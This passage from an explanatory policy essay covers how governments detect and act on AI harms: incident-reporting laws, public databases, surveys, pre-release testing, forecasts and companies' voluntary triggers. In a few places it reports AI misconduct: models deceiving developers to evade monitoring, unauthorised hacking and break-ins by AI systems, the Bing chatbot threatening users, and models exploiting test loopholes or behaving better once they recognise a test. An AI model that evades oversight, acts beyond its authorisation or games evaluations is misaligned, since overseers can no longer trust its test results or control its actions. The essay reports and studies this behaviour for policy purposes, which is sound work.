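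Critics who call the focus on frontier AI a distraction could fairly cite this as a case where it took space from other harms in an influential document. Bengio and colleagues could reply that one report cannot cover everything well, and that they named another body to cover the broader concerns. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which should make the two easier to coordinate. But the 2026 edition came out five months before the panel's preliminary report and at least ten months before its comprehensive one. A ministry that used the 2025 edition as a checklist would have needed another source on the dropped topics in the meantime, and it may still need one for copyright.

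## Detecting harms through incident reports, model tests and forecasts

Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel mostly summarise evidence that others have collected, so governments also need ways to collect it. The best method depends on the time horizon. People can report a harm that has just happened to them. A harm that builds slowly, such as a loss of skills, involves no single incident that anyone could report, so it becomes visible only when someone measures the same thing year after year. For harms that have not happened yet, officials have to rely on tests of AI models and, further ahead, on forecasts.

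### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
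- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

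This list is narrow. If a thief copied the parameters of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone got hurt. An AI system could also break into a company's database without meeting any of the four conditions. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI incident of July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law after the governor vetoed a broader bill, considers the narrower approach a mistake.

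New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on reporting frontier AI incidents.

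The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of harm. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Faster deadlines | In force |
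| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From January 2027 |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; at most 15 days under a voluntary code | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for a death | Since August 2025 |
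| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

In both US states, the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August 2026, so a 72-hour deadline would not have started until then. Short deadlines therefore achieve little unless companies also search their own records.

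California and New York can fine a developer for failing to report an incident only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. The fines are small for companies of that size. California can demand up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Both states exempt individual reports from public records requests, so the public will learn little from them. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. California officials may pass reports to legislators, but CalMatters (2025) notes that passages may be removed to protect trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a security failure could help another attacker. But secrecy also means that another developer with the same weakness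 might not hear about it for a year.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law produces evidence for later policy. The paper also says that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. With categories this narrow, the state could receive no reports in a year with many alarming events, and legislators could easily mistake the lack of reports for safety.

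Without such laws, governments depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that OpenAI described formal plans for responding to incidents, but the institute found no information on a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. The US may soon have a national rule. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) describes a bill from three members of Congress that would require AI companies to report safety incidents. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

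### What public databases can and can't count

Two public collections of AI incidents don't depend on companies' cooperation. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles. Its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to scan the world's news and group articles similarly. It also records hazards, events that could have led to harm.

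Both collections are good for noticing new kinds of harm but much worse for measuring how common a harm is, because they mostly contain what journalists found interesting. They will probably include a fake video of a politician, but they will miss a case in which a job applicant never learns that software rejected her.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Such a rise has at least three possible explanations, because

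reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that people report.

In this example, with invented numbers, reports double from 100 to 200 for three different reasons:

| | Users | Harms per million users | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if use doubles | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
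| Year 2, if reporting doubles | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2, if the product becomes more dangerous | 50 million | 40 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

If only reporting has doubled, harm hasn't increased, and the government may just have publicised its hotline well. In the other two cases, twice as many people are harmed, but only the last gives us reason to think the product itself got worse. New reporting laws will also raise the counts, so the first years of data under them can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

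To tell these cases apart, officials need the number of users, which companies have, and the share of harms that people report. They can estimate that share from two overlapping lists. Suppose a consumer hotline records 60 cases of fraud with cloned voices, the police record 50, and 10 cases are on both lists. The police have then recorded 10 of the hotline's 60 cases, or one in six. If they recorded the same share of all cases, their 50 cases are one-sixth of about 300. The two lists together contain 100 of those, or about a third. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If the hotline tells callers to contact the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

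### Near misses and the example of aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

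The US aviation regulator responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, studies the reports and sends out warnings. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports, but that total is not used to measure how dangerous flying is.

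Anthropic learned from another AI company when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records, but this depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would capture few near misses, because three of their four categories require harm to have already occurred.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the US from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. It considers choices such as whether a regulator or another agency should receive reports, and how to combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. An AI reporting system based on aviation's would require reports of serious harm and have a separate, confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that can't impose fines.

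Aviation's reporting system may not transfer completely to AI. A pilot who reports a mistake protects her own licence, but an AI engineer who reports one has no licence to protect and might lose his job. There are also thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the names from a report may not hide which company it concerns. An AI reporting channel would probably need to give its users legal protection as well as anonymity.

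### Harms that build slowly

Incident reports miss gradual changes, such as a profession shrinking by 2% a year. Governments usually track these changes through repeated surveys. The US Current Population Survey, for example, collects data on work from about 60,000 households each month. Surveys like this measure national unemployment well but are often too small to follow one occupation.

Suppose unemployment among translators rises from 4% to 6%. If a survey reaches 500 translators each year, the margin of error on the change is about 2.7 percentage points, so a real rise of this size could look like chance. With 2,000 translators, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect the rise. But even a large survey can miss people who change jobs, because a translator who now drives a van counts as an employed driver. Tax or payroll records that follow the same people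 over time avoid this problem.

In 2025 economists at Stanford University used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. This may be an early sign of job loss from AI, but it could also partly reflect higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring that began at about the same time. Payroll data alone can't be used to separate these causes.

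Surveys also have to ask the same question each time. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of firms using AI rose from about 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Qiao and colleagues note that the 2025 survey added a category for generating images, video and audio, so some of the rise may come from that change. When a statistical office has to change its wording, it can ask half the sample the old question and half the new one for a year, then compare the answers. Results also depend on who is surveyed. In a 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI. This doesn't contradict Eurostat's 20%, which covers only EU firms with at least ten workers.

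To detect whether AI weakens people's skills, officials need to measure how well people work without it, both before and after it is introduced. Four Polish endoscopy centres had such data for AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the drop does not prove that the AI weakened the doctors' skills.

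A ministry can't go back and measure what people could do before they had AI, so it should start measuring early, even for harms it considers unlikely. Testing how well a sample of pupils or trainee lawyers write without AI costs little, and repeating the test every year would show whether writing skills had begun to decline.

### Testing models before and after release

For harms a few years off, a government can test whether AI models already have the skills those harms would require. Testers choose a harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and identify the steps that are hard for people to do without help. They then build tasks that require those steps and have skilled people attempt them for comparison. The model gets the tools and computing power that a determined attacker would have. Ideally, the testers use a version without safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise look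 like a lack of ability. In separate tests, they try to get past the safeguards on the public version.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, through voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to poorly protected companies and may not hold for one with a good security team.

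According to the institute's December 2025 report on AI trends, its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but doing so was getting harder. For requests about biological weapons, it took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards can therefore delay an attacker considerably, but a government that saw only the first finding might conclude that they are useless.

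Testing has to continue after release because people keep finding better ways to use a model. A new tool or a larger computing budget can reveal skills that the first tests missed, and open-weight models may reach the public before any government has seen them. Later tests can also uncover bad behaviour, such as the unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 that the institute reported in August 2026.

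Publishing test results also matters, since legislators and other countries can't act on results they never see. Kornbluh, who wants binding rules, criticises the US government's new testing programme for being voluntary and secret. Testers may have good reasons to withhold the details of an attack, but they can usually publish the score and the conditions of the test. A government should decide separately what to do when a model does badly, preferably before the result comes in.

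### When tests miss real behaviour

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world, a problem called the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing became harder during 2025, as models more often exploited loopholes in tests or distinguished tests from real use. A model that exploits a loophole can look more capable than it is, and one that recognises a test may look safer than it is.

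In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave AI models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time. The figure for people was about 92%, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show that they would behave differently during tests.

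AI models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic found some evidence of this. When it suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This effect could make tests greatly understate harm. If a model does something harmful in 10% of real opportunities, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers would measure a rate of only 2%.

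Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added road tests to its laboratory tests. Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but the remedy is much the same. Testers can build tasks from real work so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, and developers can check samples of real use after release while protecting users' privacy.

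Models can also mistake real life for a test, as in Anthropic's four break-ins, when they kept treating real companies' systems as part of a simulation. Making tests indistinguishable from real life would help testers measure behaviour, but a model that often encounters such tests may have more reason to doubt that a real system is real. Developers therefore need to train models to act carefully whenever they are unsure whether a system is real.

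### Scenarios and expert forecasts

Tests reveal little about harms that depend on AI nobody has built yet. Officials can prepare for these with scenarios, which describe several possible futures but need not estimate how likely each one is. The International AI Safety Report 2026 draws on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit. It says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

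A ministry can use such scenarios to test its plans. A retraining programme that takes five years to set up might work well if AI progress slows but be useless if it accelerates. The ministry can also write down what it would expect to see by a certain date in each scenario, so that it notices which one is coming true. Even a good set of scenarios can leave out what happens, and a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it is.

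Forecasts add probabilities, so officials can score them. The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance but states a probability of p, her expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²,

which is lowest when p = 0.7. There she expects 0.21, whereas claiming to be certain would give her an expected score of 0.30. Exaggerating to get attention therefore costs her points.

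In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. About half were specialists in various risks, and the others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which gives the groups Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Anyone who relied on either group's forecast would have been unprepared for how quickly AI progressed in mathematics.

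The groups disagreed even more about the long term. The typical specialist in AI risk put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, the gap had hardly narrowed. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found no clear relation between people's accuracy and how worried they were about the long term. Governments therefore can't use near-term scores to decide which group to believe about extinction.

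The Brier score also works poorly for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, almost the same despite the tenfold difference in their forecasts. The logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, separates them better, at 4.6 and 6.9. But a government can't wait for the disaster to find out who was right. It can ask the same forecasters whether an earlier sign will appear, such as an AI completing a network attack against active defenders by the end of 2027, and how much that would change their estimate of the later harm. It can score the first answer within about a year, and the second at least shows what evidence would change the forecasters' minds.

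### Reports that keep up with the evidence

Legislators rarely have time to read test results and forecasts themselves, so they rely on summaries, which go out of date. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. Later that year its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and two lead writers concluded that "the field is advancing far too fast for a single annual report", and they published the first of two shorter Key Updates before the second edition in February 2026. They noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% that year.

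More frequent updates give readers more recent evidence. Suppose a yearly report takes four months to write and review after its authors stop collecting evidence. Someone who opens it on a random day will see evidence that is ten months old on average, and at METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about fivefold in that time. With an update every six months that takes two months to prepare, the evidence is five months old on average, and task length has a little more than doubled.

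Short updates come out faster, but they can't cover as much as a full edition or go through the same rounds of review by outside specialists, industry, civil society and the report's international advisory panel. The two formats complement each other if the updates concentrate on what has changed and the full edition corrects the updates' mistakes.

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year the panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others, but it doesn't recommend particular policies. Its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel's assessments are most valuable to countries that have no testing institute of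 their own, because neither an AI company nor a rival government controls them. But the panel has no power to test models or demand records, so it can't assess the confidential incident reports in California and New York unless those states share them.

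## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

Incident reports, tests and forecasts rarely settle whether a harm justifies a new law, so officials have to decide how much evidence to demand. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If officials act early, their rules may prove ineffective, but if they wait, the rules may come after the damage.

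Waiting does not always bring better evidence, because the technology changes while researchers study it. When explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said that studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Deciding when to act is hardest for harms that depend on future capabilities, where the evidence comes mainly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

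Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a solution. Others have proposed that governments wait for demonstrated harm, act early when a harm would be irreversible, start with laws that produce evidence, or agree in advance on what evidence will trigger action.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The case for waiting starts from three premises: rules are costly and hard to repeal, forecasts about new technology are unreliable, and existing law already covers much of what people do with AI. If all three are true, a legislature should wait until someone demonstrates a harm that existing law can't handle.

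*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view to criticise it. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the broader bill that preceded SB 53, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check the estimates against.

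Acting on a false alarm can do damage. In 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier at a US army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccinations stopped within three months, when doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder.

But the argument for waiting depends on two more conditions, which its supporters seldom state. The harm has to arrive slowly enough for a later law to prevent most of it, and someone has to collect the evidence in the meantime. Gradual job loss probably meets the first condition, but a biological attack does not. Collecting the evidence often depends on companies that would prefer not to publish their failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, according to Casper and colleagues.

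Some people also demand proof of harms that others consider well documented. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". A high standard of evidence therefore does not necessarily favour acting on present harms over future ones.

### Acting early on irreversible harm

Supporters of early action reply that, for some harms, the first conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself. If the damage would be irreversible, a government has to act on weaker evidence or give up on prevention.

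A good safety record can be weak evidence when a system has had few chances to fail. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that engineers neglected warnings partly because of this record. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

This argument needs a limit, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. A reasonable minimum for acting is a plausible account of how the harm would happen, with test results or past cases to support at least some of its steps. Early action can also do irreversible harm, such as when a rule delays a medicine and patients die waiting for it.

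The argument is at its best for open-weight models, which no later law could recall.

### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is a reason to pass some laws sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Knowing little about a danger can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a good reason to require the information that would show whether one is needed.

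They list 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register their most capable models, let outsiders assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. The UK and the US had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

Companies would not record some of this evidence unless the law required it. Lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Outside researchers who test whether they can get past a model's safeguards usually have to break the developer's terms of use, so they risk a ban or a lawsuit. A law could protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report what they find.

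The paper also attacks how people use the phrase "evidence-based policy". In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

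These cases show that an industry can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, but Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. The swine flu campaign would support the opposite lesson. A better way to judge a call for more evidence is to ask the people making it what findings would change their minds and whether they would support a law to collect that evidence.

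By that standard, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others called for risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Bommasani and his colleagues applied the high standard only to highly committal measures, and they also called for incident reporting and monitoring.

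*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani helped write, recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy". Medicine can often insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for that, so the report also accepts systematic analysis as evidence. Both sides therefore want governments to gather more evidence. They disagree mainly about how freely governments should restrict AI in the meantime.

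Process rules are riskier than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Companies can produce documents that reveal little, and officials may find them reassuring. Even good evidence prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

### A worked decision

To see how these arguments fit together, suppose a harm has a 10% chance of being real and would cost 100 units if it is. A rule costs 4 units and halves any harm still to come.

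If the government acts now, the rule costs 4 for certain and leaves a 10% chance of half the harm, which is 50. The expected cost is 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 9. Never acting has an expected cost of 10, so the rule is barely worth having.

The government could instead wait a year and adopt the rule only if the harm proves real. Let f be the share of the harm that falls in that year. If the harm is real, the government suffers 100f, then pays 4 and suffers half of what remains. The expected cost is

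0.1 × [100f + 4 + 50(1 − f)] = 5.4 + 5f.

This is below 9 when f is below 0.72, so waiting results in a smaller loss unless more than 72% of the harm falls in the first year.

Waiting saves the cost of the rule if the harm turns out not to be real, an expected saving of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. But the government loses the chance to halve the first year's harm, an expected loss of 0.1 × 50f = 5f. The saving and the loss are equal when f is 72%. If the chance that the harm is real rises to 30%, the saving falls to 2.8, the loss rises to 15f, and the break-even value of f drops to about 19%.

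| Version of the example | Waiting is cheaper unless the first year's share of the harm exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 72% |
| Harm has a 30% chance of being real | 19% |
| Harm would cost 500 | 14% |
| Rule costs 1 a year for four years, and the government can repeal it after one | 18% |
| Test after a year misses a real harm half the time | 52% |
| Rule removes only a tenth of the harm | Waiting is always cheaper |

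An irreversible harm does more damage because society can't recover from it, which could raise the loss in the example from 100 to 500. It may also become impossible to prevent long before anyone suffers it. If a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model in March and the damage continues for ten years, any damage that a later rule couldn't prevent counts towards the first year's share.

A badly aimed rule is a strong reason to wait. At the original 10% chance of harm, if the rule removes only a tenth of the harm, the expected loss from acting now is 4 + 0.1 × 90 = 13, compared with 10 from doing nothing. A rule has to remove at least 40% of the harm to do at least as well as doing nothing.

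Waiting is less attractive when the test can miss real harm, because the government then takes a clean result as a reason not to act and the full harm of 100 follows. If a fifth of the harm falls in the first year, waiting costs 8.2 with a test that misses half of real harms and 6.4 with a reliable one. A reporting law that made the test reliable would therefore be worth up to 1.8, nearly half the cost of the rule.

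Officials don't need an exact probability to use this method, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. If half the harm would fall in the first year, acting now is better than waiting whenever the chance that the harm is real exceeds about 14%. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 60% could therefore agree to act, but they would still disagree if one of them put it at 1%.

The example assumes that a rule takes effect immediately. If a law takes two years to take effect, a government that waits one year before starting work on it leaves the public unprotected for three. It could shorten the delay by deciding during the first year what it would do if the harm proved real.

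### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that brings a stated safeguard or power into force. People who disagree about whether a danger is real can still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help novices make weapons gives up little by accepting restrictions that apply only if tests show that it does. In 1976 the US government could have stored the swine flu vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it, as some experts suggested at the time.

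*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers for ministries, courts and regulators. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has tested the proposal, and it leaves each institution to set its own thresholds.

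To write a usable trigger, officials have to specify what to measure, what level triggers action, who takes the measurement and how often, what action follows, and who can enforce it. The level is hard to set because test results vary by chance. Suppose a law restricts any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach three successes only about 62% of the time, so the test would miss it about 38% of the time. Requiring only one success would catch that model 97% of the time, but would also catch about 40% of models with a true success rate of 5%. Testers can reduce both kinds of error by running more attempts.

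The trigger also has to leave enough time to put the safeguard in place. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and must be ready when AI can complete 40-hour tasks. At METR's latest rate of growth, work has to start when AI can complete tasks of about 15 hours.

Most existing AI triggers are in companies' own voluntary policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, says one aim was to make developers work more urgently on safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. In the versions Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reached "critical". Most of these policies focus on weapons, hacking and highly autonomous AI. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically set no explicit numerical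 limit on risk.

### Anthropic's trigger for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

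Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year. At double the rate, they would make it 81 times as effective in a year.

When Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. It also plans to publish the results, with outside review. The policy separately lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

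The trigger was hard to apply in its first few months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

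On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Allowing expectations to count was sensible because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that produced it is already over. But counting them also makes the decision harder to check. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them as information that could help competitors.

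### How triggers fail

Vague wording is the most common problem. An earlier version of the same trigger referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 because readers could have read it as doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Even with clearer wording, nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold increase in its rate from a doubling.

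Anthropic had the same difficulty with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A trigger can require the same precaution whenever a developer can't show that a model is below the threshold, though this means developers will sometimes restrict a model that was safe.

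Companies can also weaken a trigger as they approach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with plans for itself and recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

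That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up the old commitment just as it was becoming harder to keep. The company acknowledged that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Three months later, it also reworded the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons.

Some revisions are improvements, and a trigger that nobody can correct would be worse than one that can be revised. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were less reliable. That may be true, but models can also improve much more in six months than in three. Anthropic publishes its changes, so outsiders can at least argue about them. A government could go further and require developers to judge each model by the threshold that was in force when testing began.

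The most serious failure is that nobody outside the company can enforce the trigger. METR could say that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, but it could not require the safeguards to take effect. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gives management less control over who checks its work. Across the industry, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their policies, and cite a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

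A company can also act without a trigger. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic alone will decide whether its progress is good enough, and it said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

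Anthropic says in its own policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft proposal from the company under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Before a model has caused any harm, these figures can only be estimated, so the law would also have to specify who makes the estimate and how confident they need to be.

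## Writing rules that can change as AI changes

After a government decides to act, it can take years to write a rule, pass it and put it into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, won't apply until December 2027. Such delays are a reason to write laws that officials can adjust without starting again.

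### The timetable of the EU AI Act

| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 1.6 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | 2.1 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
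| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts | 7.3 |

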